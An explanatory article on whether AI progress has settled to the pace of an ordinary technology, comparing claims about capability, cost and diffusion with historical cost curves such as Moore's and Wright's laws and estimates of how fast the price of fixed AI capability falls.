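# Has AI progress settled to the pace of an ordinary technology? Cost, speed, capability and the dispute over transformative AI

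## Three different claims behind "AI is an ordinary technology"

Most of the current argument about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns large language models. These programs learn to continue a passage of text by training on enormous amounts of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first such chatbot to reach a mass public, in November 2022. Four years later, people who follow the field closely still disagree about what sort of technology AI is. Some think it is now improving much as computers and batteries have, getting a little cheaper and faster every year, and that society will absorb it as it absorbed electricity. Others think the models of 2025 and 2026 mark the start of a change with no good precedent. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question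 Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), reduced the disagreement to whether AI is "normal".

Whether AI progress has settled to an ordinary pace is hard to answer, partly because people use "normal" and "ordinary" for three separate claims. The first is that the ability of AI models has levelled off. The second is that it still grows, but at the steady rate of earlier technologies and mostly as lower cost and higher speed. The third is that it may grow very fast while its effects spread slowly. These claims need different evidence, and someone can be right about one and badly wrong about the other two.

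A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Models read and write text in tokens, "usually a few letters or a short word each" according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, and providers charge per million tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, compared with $1.25 and $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark, according to Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse*. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score different models.

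### Who holds which claim

By late 2026, few prominent writers defend the plain claim that AI progress has levelled off. The worry goes back to at least 2023, when The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* warned that the limits of current methods "may soon be upon us", and cited a forecast that high-quality text for training might run out by 2026. Stanford's AI100 study, in which a panel of experts assesses the state of AI every five years, comes closest to an institutional version of the claim today. The panel thinks that ever more computing power and data drove the main advances since 2021, and that this approach is now short of good new data and too expensive, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report*. But it expects a next phase built on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It does not forecast how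 much progress that phase will bring.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, now writes at least as much about the money in AI as about what the models can do. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he points to price wars, a lack of profits and unreliable output. He grants that "there is an argument that things are improving" but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment.

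The evidence suggests that AI progress has not generally stalled. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reached the conclusion stated in the title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The results are uneven, though. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That result doesn't establish that progress has levelled off, because a low score on one date can show a weakness but not whether it is shrinking.

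The steady-rate claim appears mostly in the business press. PYMNTS notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks. Big Technology describes a personal assistant from Meta that works well without a frontier model, and cites a study by the payments company Ramp in which frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% to 45% during August 2026. These are facts about what buyers need. A firm whose work last year's model already does well will buy the cheaper model whether or not frontier models are improving quickly. One month of spending is also weak evidence of a trend, and Big Technology concedes that the ratio has swung back and forth.

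Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, holds a more careful version in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology" but no sudden explosion. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, part of his case is that the rate of progress shows no sign yet of rising. Naam therefore accepts the part of the steady-rate claim that says progress is constant, but not the part that says its pace is ordinary.

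The main proponents of the slow-spread claim are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who were both at Princeton when the Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and also call them transformative. They expect AI to have economic and social effects on that scale over decades, because firms and institutions need time to turn a new method into products and then to reorganize around them. They also use "normal technology" as a prescription, arguing that people should treat AI as a tool they can and should keep under control.

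In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they predict slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall but because impacts will be slow". Many readers had taken their original essay for a prediction that AI would stall, and interest in it jumped after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since neither a weak release nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. The commentator Richard Hanania makes the same distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He writes that those who predicted that AI would get much better very fast "have clearly been correct", but that the growth and job losses that were supposed to follow have yet to appear.

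This makes the slow-spread claim very hard to test with benchmarks, and its authors call it almost tautological. But they also make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

### Steady growth, stalls and acceleration

Much of the confusion around the steady-rate claim comes from arithmetic. A quantity grows at a constant exponential rate when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it doubles every T months, its yearly factor is 2 to the power 12/T; if it doubles every d days, the factor is 2 to the power 365/d. A doubling time of 24 months gives 2 to the power ½, or about 1.4 times a year. A doubling time of 4 months gives 2 to the power 3, or 8 times a year. The gap widens quickly with time:

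| Doubling time | Factor after one year | Factor after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 2 | 32 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | about 380 |
| 4 months | 8 | about 33,000 |
| 3 months | 16 | about 1 million |

Conversely, the doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor. For a falling quantity, the same formula gives the halving time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. At that rate, the price halves about every 3.2 months.

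A series that grows at a constant rate can look like an explosion if measured by its yearly gain, or like business as usual if measured by its yearly growth factor. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR rates a task by how long a human expert needs for it. At the start of 2026, the best measured model could do software tasks of about five hours half the time. If that length doubled exactly twice a year, it would grow from 5 hours to 20 after one year, 80 after two and 320 after three. The yearly gain would rise from 15 hours to 60 and then 240, while the yearly growth factor would stay at 4.

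A logarithmic scale is the one to use for questions about the rate of progress. Equal distances on it represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Constant exponential growth appears as a straight rising line, however steep. The line goes flat if growth stalls and bends upward if the growth rate increases.

People mistake steady progress both for accelerating progress and for modest progress. Tom's Hardware calls the fall in AI prices "accelerating", although a constant 13-fold fall each year is a steady rate. Progress by a factor of 8 every year is as steady as progress by a factor of 1.4, but only the 1.4 rate resembles the progress of most technologies.

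### What a "qualitative shift" could mean

The opposing camp also combines several claims. The philosopher Dan Williams separates three in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). The first is that AI systems will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. The second is that the resulting loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams thinks the direction is right but doubts the speed and scale. Many people on this side talk of a qualitative shift, which can mean at least three things.

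It can mean a break in trend, which is a lasting change in the rate of improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the line gets steeper and stays steeper. A single excellent model is not enough to show this, since it may raise the line once without changing its slope. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes that progress is accelerating, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the publicly released models alone are consistent with a single step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no change in slope. He bases his argument for acceleration on the company's unreleased models.

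Noisy measurements make breaks in the trend even harder to spot. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the five-hour model, was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old trend would have put it between six and seven hours, which is well below the estimate but still inside the interval.

A model has a new kind of ability when it can do something no earlier model could do at any price. Williams gives the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which an Anthropic mathematician announced in November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. The blogger oliviahelens makes the broadest argument of this type in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She argues that earlier technologies complemented human thinking whereas AI emulates it, so the change "can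 be slow and still be categorically different". In her view, slow adoption is a fact about institutions and tells us little about the technology they are adopting. This is a fair objection to inferring from AI's slow spread that it is the same kind of thing as electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they never sorted technologies into normal and abnormal, and only advise treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

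New abilities can appear without a break in trend. A model that improves at a constant rate will keep crossing thresholds, and each crossing looks sudden to people who were waiting for it. Researchers' choice of metric can also make abilities seem to emerge abruptly, as in research by Schaeffer and colleagues that The Gradient cites.

The remaining meaning is recursive self-improvement, a self-reinforcing loop in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Such a loop can exist but be too weak to produce runaway progress. Naam thinks today's loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A break in the trend wouldn't prove that a loop exists, because more money or a new method could also cause the break.

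The two camps even disagree about whether self-improvement matters much. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that it is a crux for Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, which forecasts superintelligence within a few years. They hardly consider it one themselves, because they think the tightest limits on AI lie outside the systems and that no improvement in technical design can remove them.

### Transformative AI

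The two camps mean different things by "transformative". The most common technical definition of transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, but there are weaker and stronger definitions.

In the weak sense of "transformative", AI qualifies if it raises productivity and changes habits as the internet did. AI can then be both transformative and ordinary, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, and most of the dispute disappears.

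AI would be transformative in the strong sense if it pushed trend growth in output per person above 3% a year and growth then kept accelerating. Some economic models predict this if machines automate innovation itself. According to The Gradient, trend growth in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3%, a rate at which income per person doubles about every 23 years.

Other definitions are based on whether a system can equal or beat humans at all economically valuable tasks. The Gradient argues for using observed economic effects instead, because real-world impact may depend on tasks nobody thought to list.

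The choice of definition matters because a model's abilities and its economic effect can differ greatly. The Gradient describes a hypothetical economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings, where AI makes the writing 100 times faster. If each activity takes half of all work, and people still want both in the same proportion, the work needed for the same output falls to 50.5% of what it was. The economy only roughly doubles, because AI has not sped up construction. Under an economic definition, therefore, nobody can call a model transformative on the day of its release, however well it scores on tests.

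### What each claim predicts

Hanania notes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who think AI is normal look at market indicators, while their opponents look at capability curves. These are different rows of the table below. Price and speed do the least to distinguish the views, because even a stalled technology can get cheaper and faster. The row for AI research is easy to misread. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and that humans remain central to the work. Both findings are compatible with steady progress, slow spread and a coming feedback loop.

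| | Ability has levelled off | Ability grows at a steady, ordinary rate | Ability may grow fast, effects spread slowly | Qualitative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price of a fixed capability** | Falls | Falls at a constant rate, and is the main form of progress | Falls, at any rate | Falls, possibly faster each year |
| **Speed** | Rises for existing abilities | Rises at a constant rate | Rises, at any rate | Rises, possibly faster each year |
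| **Benchmark scores** | Stay flat on new, harder tests | Improve at the same rate as before | May take any path, including a steep one | Improve at a lastingly higher rate, or show abilities no earlier model had |
| **AI research** | AI helps, and models hardly improve | AI helps, and the rate of progress stays constant | AI may do most tasks, and outside limits still bind | AI speeds up the making of its successors, by more each time |
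| **Economy** | Gains stop at what present models can do | Gains build up as prices fall | Gains become large over decades | Growth leaves its historical range within years |

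## How fast ordinary technologies improve

Anyone who says that AI improves at an ordinary pace needs a figure for how fast other technologies improve. Researchers have collected such figures since the 1930s, mostly as the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of something, such as a transistor or a kilogram of plastic. The rates differ enormously. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, while a watt of solar capacity became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*

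### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Economists now use "Moore's law" more generally, for the hypothesis that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost, t is the time in years, and μ is the yearly logarithmic rate, which is negative if the cost falls. The yearly percentage change is e^μ − 1. Suppose a component costs $100 and gets 10% cheaper every year. It will cost $90 after one year, $59 after five and $35 after ten, and its price halves every 6.6 years.

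Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of aircraft costs, which gave rise to the hypothesis that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

p(x) = p₀ · (x/x₀)^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, that factor is 0.8, so every doubling cuts the cost by 20%. A product that costs $100 when the factory has made 1,000 units will cost $80 at 2,000 units, $64 at 4,000 and about $51 at 8,000. The cost depends on cumulative production rather than time, so it stops falling if production stops.

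People usually interpret Wright's law as learning by doing, whereas Moore's law makes progress look inevitable. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design, not new designs. But the two laws make the same prediction if cumulative production grows exponentially. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls at a constant rate of about 7% a year, which matches the exponential decline that Moore's law predicts.

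Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasting to test Wright's law and Moore's law on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date, forecast the later costs and measured the error. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts tended to err in the same direction.

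These forecasts have wide margins of error. Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

In their data, beer and offshore gas pipelines improve exponentially, as computer hardware does, but hardware stands out for its rate of improvement. This contradicts the common belief that exponential improvement is rare outside computing. They quote Bill Gates, who shared that belief and thought people had been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

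Under Wright's law, costs can fall quickly in a very young industry because its cumulative production can double several times in a year. If cumulative production grows tenfold in a year, it doubles 3.3 times, and an ordinary 20% saving per doubling cuts the cost by 52%. A record annual fall in cost can therefore come from a record expansion of output, even if producers learn no more than usual from each doubling.

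### Rates across technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost series and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. The table converts some of their logarithmic rates into yearly percentages and halving times.

| Technology | Years of data | Yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 14 months |
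| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −30% | 23 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | −8% | 9 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −4% | 17 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | cost rises |

Only five of the 53 improving technologies got more than 12% cheaper a year: the top four in the table and DRAM, a type of computer memory. The median was about 7%. So computer chips, which many people have in mind when they call exponential progress normal, got cheaper unusually fast.

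Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by the technology's usual rate plus a random shock, and the effect of the shock is permanent. Under the more common assumption of a fixed trend line, costs would return to the line after a very good year. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, and it also fits an AI release that raises the line without changing its slope.

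Cost series exist only for technologies that someone has tracked. Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to get around this by sorting the whole US patent system into 1,757 technology domains. They predicted how fast performance improves in each domain from the centrality of its patents, a measure of their importance in the network of patent citations. The predictions range from 2% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 216%, according to MIT News, and the fastest domains are mostly software.

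The top figure, 216% a year, is ambiguous. If it is an ordinary percentage, performance grows 3.2-fold a year and doubles about every seven months. As a logarithmic rate, of the kind Farmer and Lafond use, it would mean 8.7-fold growth a year and a doubling time of less than four months. Either way, it is a prediction from patent citations, which is weaker evidence than a measured series of costs.

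Computing has the longest record of fast improvement. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and performance for 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to modern computers. His unit of performance is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Performance has improved since manual computing by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard.

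That improvement sped up sharply around 1940. In an earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus put the gain over the century before World War II at perhaps tenfold, or about 2.3% a year. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by 55% a year on average, doubling every 19 months. Computing, which people now regard as an ordinary technology, therefore went through a major break in trend.

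Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s. Processor performance on an industry-standard set of tests had risen about 100-fold since 2000, or a little over 20% a year.

### Long-run measures of AI

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, applied the same kind of analysis to AI. They counted papers and patents and tracked chess ratings, language modelling and image recognition. They also built an index from 8,858 benchmarks, each a combination of a task and a dataset. Whenever a model beats the previous best result on a benchmark, the index rises in proportion to the improvement. Benchmarks with more entries count for more. New benchmarks are added over time, so the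 index can keep rising after old ones saturate.

Most of these measures grew exponentially at roughly constant rates for long periods. Papers and patents doubled every ten years and the benchmark measures every 2.5 to 3 years, which is slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Douglas and Verstyuk explain the slower figure with a standard economic formula for output:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

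Y is research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from the share of payroll in the research industry instead of fitting them to the AI data. With a fixed number of researchers, doubling computing power multiplies output by only 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Output therefore doubles only after computing power has doubled five times, which takes ten years if computing power doubles every two years.

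This supports the view that AI has progressed steadily, but with two large reservations. First, Douglas and Verstyuk found faster growth in recent years. Since 2012, for example, patents had grown as fast as the benchmark measures, probably because AI took a growing share of all computing. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had revenue equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Second, their benchmark data end in November 2024, before any of the models that started the present dispute. A constant rate up to 2024 provides a baseline for detecting a later change in pace, but it cannot show that none occurred.

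### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing AI's progress with that of solar panels or transistors requires holding quality constant. Television sets got better as well as cheaper, so their price alone understates the progress. Nordhaus found much larger price falls for computers than the official statistics showed because he measured their performance rather than their components. The equivalent for AI is to track the price of a fixed capability, because the price of the newest model can stay the same for years while buyers get far more for it.

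The unit of measurement also has to stay the same, and even engineers can disagree about which unit to use. Coyle and Hampton distinguish how quickly a processor finishes one task from how many tasks it completes in a given time. Improvement in the first measure slowed around 2005. The second kept improving at its old rate until about 2015, because chips with several cores can work on many tasks at once. The date of the slowdown therefore depends on the measure. Solar power poses a similar problem because modules have become cheaper faster than the rest of a solar installation.

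A few years of data are rarely enough to estimate a rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improve fastest also fluctuate the most. For DNA sequencing, a rough 95% interval based on their figures runs from a 1.4-fold to a 3.9-fold fall in cost per year. The choice of period can matter as much as noise. Nordhaus's figure of 55% a year covers the period from 1940, but he got 30 to 35% when he counted from 1900 in the 2002 version of *The Progress of Computing*.

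The choice of what to compare can distort the result in either direction. Comparing the AI benchmark with the steepest price fall to the median technology will almost always make AI look extraordinary, while comparing average AI progress to DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 66 series, may make AI look ordinary. The historical sample also over-represents successful technologies. Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly by data availability, and their forecasting tests exclude the 13 technologies without clear improvement, including nuclear power.

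#### Why capability has no rate of this kind

Most measures of AI capability lack a common unit. A dollar has a true zero and a fixed size, so "half the price" means the same thing everywhere, but a capability index usually has neither. For example, an index might give the best models of three successive years 50, 60 and 72 points, a steady growth of 20% a year. If its makers had started the scale 100 points higher, the same models would score 150, 160 and 172, and growth would seem to accelerate slightly, from 6.7% in the first year to 7.5% in the second.

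Percentage scores have a zero, but they raise a similar problem. Suppose a model gets 99% of the answers right where the previous best got 90%. Under Douglas and Verstyuk's formulas, that is a 10% improvement if the benchmark reports accuracy, but a 90% improvement if it reports the error rate, which fell from 10% to 1%. Their doubling time of 2.5 to 3 years therefore depends partly on how the creators of thousands of benchmarks chose to report results. It is not enough to establish that AI improves faster than solar panels or more slowly than transistors.

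Such an index can still help show whether AI is improving faster than it used to. If its slope suddenly triples at some date, it will also triple at that date on any smooth rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. A sharp break is therefore more than an artefact of the scale, provided the mix of tests stays comparable and the data are good enough to show it. Evidence of gradual acceleration is weaker, because a different scale can turn the curve into a straight line.

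### How fast would be out of the ordinary

To fall outside the range of the measured cost series, the cost of a fixed AI capability would have to halve in less than about ten months, and keep doing so for about a decade. The patent predictions give a stricter threshold of seven months, or just under four if the 216% is a logarithmic rate. Epoch AI estimates that AI prices fall 13-fold a year, which means they halve every 3.2 months. That would be faster than all three thresholds if it lasted about a decade.

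A single year at that rate would be less remarkable. The cost of DNA sequencing changed so unevenly from year to year that a 13-fold fall is only about two standard deviations from the average yearly change. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, as Farmer and Lafond assume, DNA sequencing would have such a year once every few decades. Several such years in a row would be far harder to attribute to chance.

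Speed alone would not make AI a different kind of technology. The price of DNA sequencing fell faster than that of transistors, yet sequencing remained a laboratory tool. Computers improved by 50% or more every year for six decades, after a break in trend much larger than any in current AI data, and they are still a standard example of normal progress. Even a record fall in AI prices would not count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who claim that AI's effects spread slowly.

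In Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, computing power has only a small effect on research output because research also needs people, and their number grows slowly. AI could differ from ordinary technologies if it could fully replace researchers, because more computing power would then mean more researchers as well. Doubling both inputs doubles output, so with computing power still doubling every two years, research output would double every two years instead of every ten. If some of that research made computing power grow faster, the growth rate of research output would rise too.

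## The falling price of a fixed level of capability

By list price alone, AI gets cheaper about as fast as computer hardware. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price tiers and found that prices halve every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds a similar rate. In 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for its GPT-3 model, and in 2026 it charged $1 per million tokens read by GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model. The price roughly halved each year, only a little faster than hard disk prices fell for two decades. But Luna can repair real software, which GPT-3 could not, so a fair comparison has to hold capability fixed.

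### One capability over time

The method starts with a benchmark score, usually one that a well-known model achieved. The researcher goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any before it. The researcher then fits a Moore's-law trend, a straight line through the logarithms of those prices. Its slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year.

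The best-known case is GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. It scored 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI recorded the cheapest model at or above that score, with a price per million tokens that assumes three tokens read for every token written:

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
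| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (new version) | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell 286-fold in 673 days, or about 21-fold a year (286^(365/673)). The fitted line, which uses all seven prices instead of only the first and last, falls about 16-fold a year.

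The estimated rate of decline depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 64.8% to 68%, the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, excludes the $20 model and keeps the other six. The fitted price then falls only about ninefold a year. Much of the decline happened in a single step, when OpenAI replaced its own model with one at a tenth of the price.

### Why the estimates range from 5 to 200

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2025 on six benchmarks, adding a new threshold each time a model set a record. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch AI used only prices from January 2024 onward, the median rose to 200-fold.

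The fastest of these lines is based on very little data, only four models from the seven months between May and December 2024. It tracks the price of matching the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. That price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 60-fold. Converting the seven-month decline to a yearly rate gives a figure of about 900-fold per year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got much lower figures, and their revision of March 2026 kept them. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, which gives the cost of running the whole test. Then they fitted one equation to all scores together:

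ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁·ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂·t

The term with s, the share of correct answers, adjusts for how good each model is, so β₂ is the yearly change in cost at any fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 26). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but the interval of 0.7 to 32 includes values below 1, which would mean that the cost rose.

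Epoch AI has since moved towards these lower figures. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year and calls the 2025 analysis less than ideal evidence. One of its examples comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. Because the later model cost more per token, the cost of that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

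Epoch AI's current figure of a 13-fold yearly fall comes from Roodman's (2026) study with Luke Emberson, *The plunging price of thought*. The study tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original after a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) applies the rate to the past five years, but Tom's Hardware notes that the measurements start in 2023 and that Epoch AI extrapolated the earlier years.

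| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens | 2021 to early 2025 | 50-fold (median) |
| Epoch AI, recent data only | Tokens | January 2024 to early 2025 | 200-fold (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full run of the benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |

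Gundlach and colleagues say their figures differ from Epoch AI's first ones because they counted the tokens used, covered a different period and included many more models. Newer models often generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a test can cost more to run even when the price per token is low. Epoch AI had left reasoning models out for this reason. When it checked six of its trends against the cost of whole tests, the largest difference was between a 400-fold annual fall in price per token and a 200-fold annual fall in cost per test, so counting tokens explains only part of the gap.

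The age of a capability probably explains more of the difference between estimates. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI's new report found that costs fall by about 66% a quarter when a capability is new and by 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. A study that follows new records for a few months will therefore report a much steeper fall than a study of older abilities, whose prices fall at a rate much closer to that of ordinary hardware.

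Popular examples tend to show faster price falls than average. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) cites OpenAI's o3, which cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score in mid-2026 for $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold in under 18 months, or at least 80-fold a year, which is six times the average in the report the example comes from.

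The estimated rate of price decline also depends on the regression method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* reports three halving times for a single coding benchmark, Aider Polyglot. Ordinary regression, which treats the prices as noisy and the dates as exact, gives 2.43 months, or a fall of about 31-fold a year. Dividing the noise between prices and dates gives 1.41 months (about 370-fold a year), and treating only the dates as noisy gives 1.03 months (about 3,200-fold a year). When the choice of regression can change the yearly factor a hundredfold, the data are too thin to support a precise rate.

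### What makes the same answer cheaper

Better chips are the easiest cause to measure. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year, or by a factor of 1.4.

The larger gains come from doing less calculation. A model normally uses all its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, to write each token, so smaller models need less calculation. They now match much larger old ones. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and scored 43.9% on MMLU, while a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion scored 64% in 2024. One way to make a small model more capable is distillation, which means training it on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's ability with 40% fewer parameters and needed 3% of its training computation. Another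 way, as the venture capital firm a16z noted in 2024, is to train a small model on far more text than would be efficient if developers only had to pay for training.

A mixture-of-experts model saves work by using only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters might calculate with only 10 billion at a time. Among open models, Gundlach and colleagues found that this design dominates at higher scores, while ordinary designs remain cheaper at low ones. They caution that the mixture models are also newer, so better data or training may explain part of their lead.

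Lower numerical precision means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and at 4 bits it takes up 35. This speeds up text generation because a chip has to fetch the parameters from memory for each new token. For the same reason, providers serve many users at once. If the chip works on the next token for 50 users together, it can fetch the parameters once for all of them. The memory that each conversation needs limits how many users a chip can serve together, but engineers have found ways to compress that as well.

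Some of these savings can run out. Developers can't keep halving the number of bits per parameter forever, and a16z doubted in 2024 that savings from this source would last. Epoch AI suspects there is also a minimum size below which a model can't be a capable general agent, however well its developers distil it.

Profit margins are the remaining cause. To separate them from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that any company can run them. Competition should keep their price close to the cost of serving them. The yearly fall then splits into three factors:

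total fall = chips × algorithms × margins

For GPQA Diamond this gives 5.3 ≈ 1.43 × 3.2 × 1.15, and for competition mathematics 11.7 ≈ 1.43 × 3.3 × 2.5. Algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation, thus contribute about threefold a year on both benchmarks, while the contribution from margins ranges from 1.15-fold to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI had looked for an effect of falling margins in its 2025 data and found no clear evidence of one.

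The threefold figure is more fragile than its agreement across two benchmarks suggests, because it depends on keeping only the models with the best combinations of score and cost. With all open models included, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than better chips alone should have delivered. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap between the two samples to developers who optimise for other things, such as speed. That explanation is plausible but untested in their data.

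### Three, six or sixty times a year

Writers often quote estimates of "algorithmic progress" beside these prices, although most of them concern the computation needed to train a model rather than to run it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a formula for a model's prediction error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

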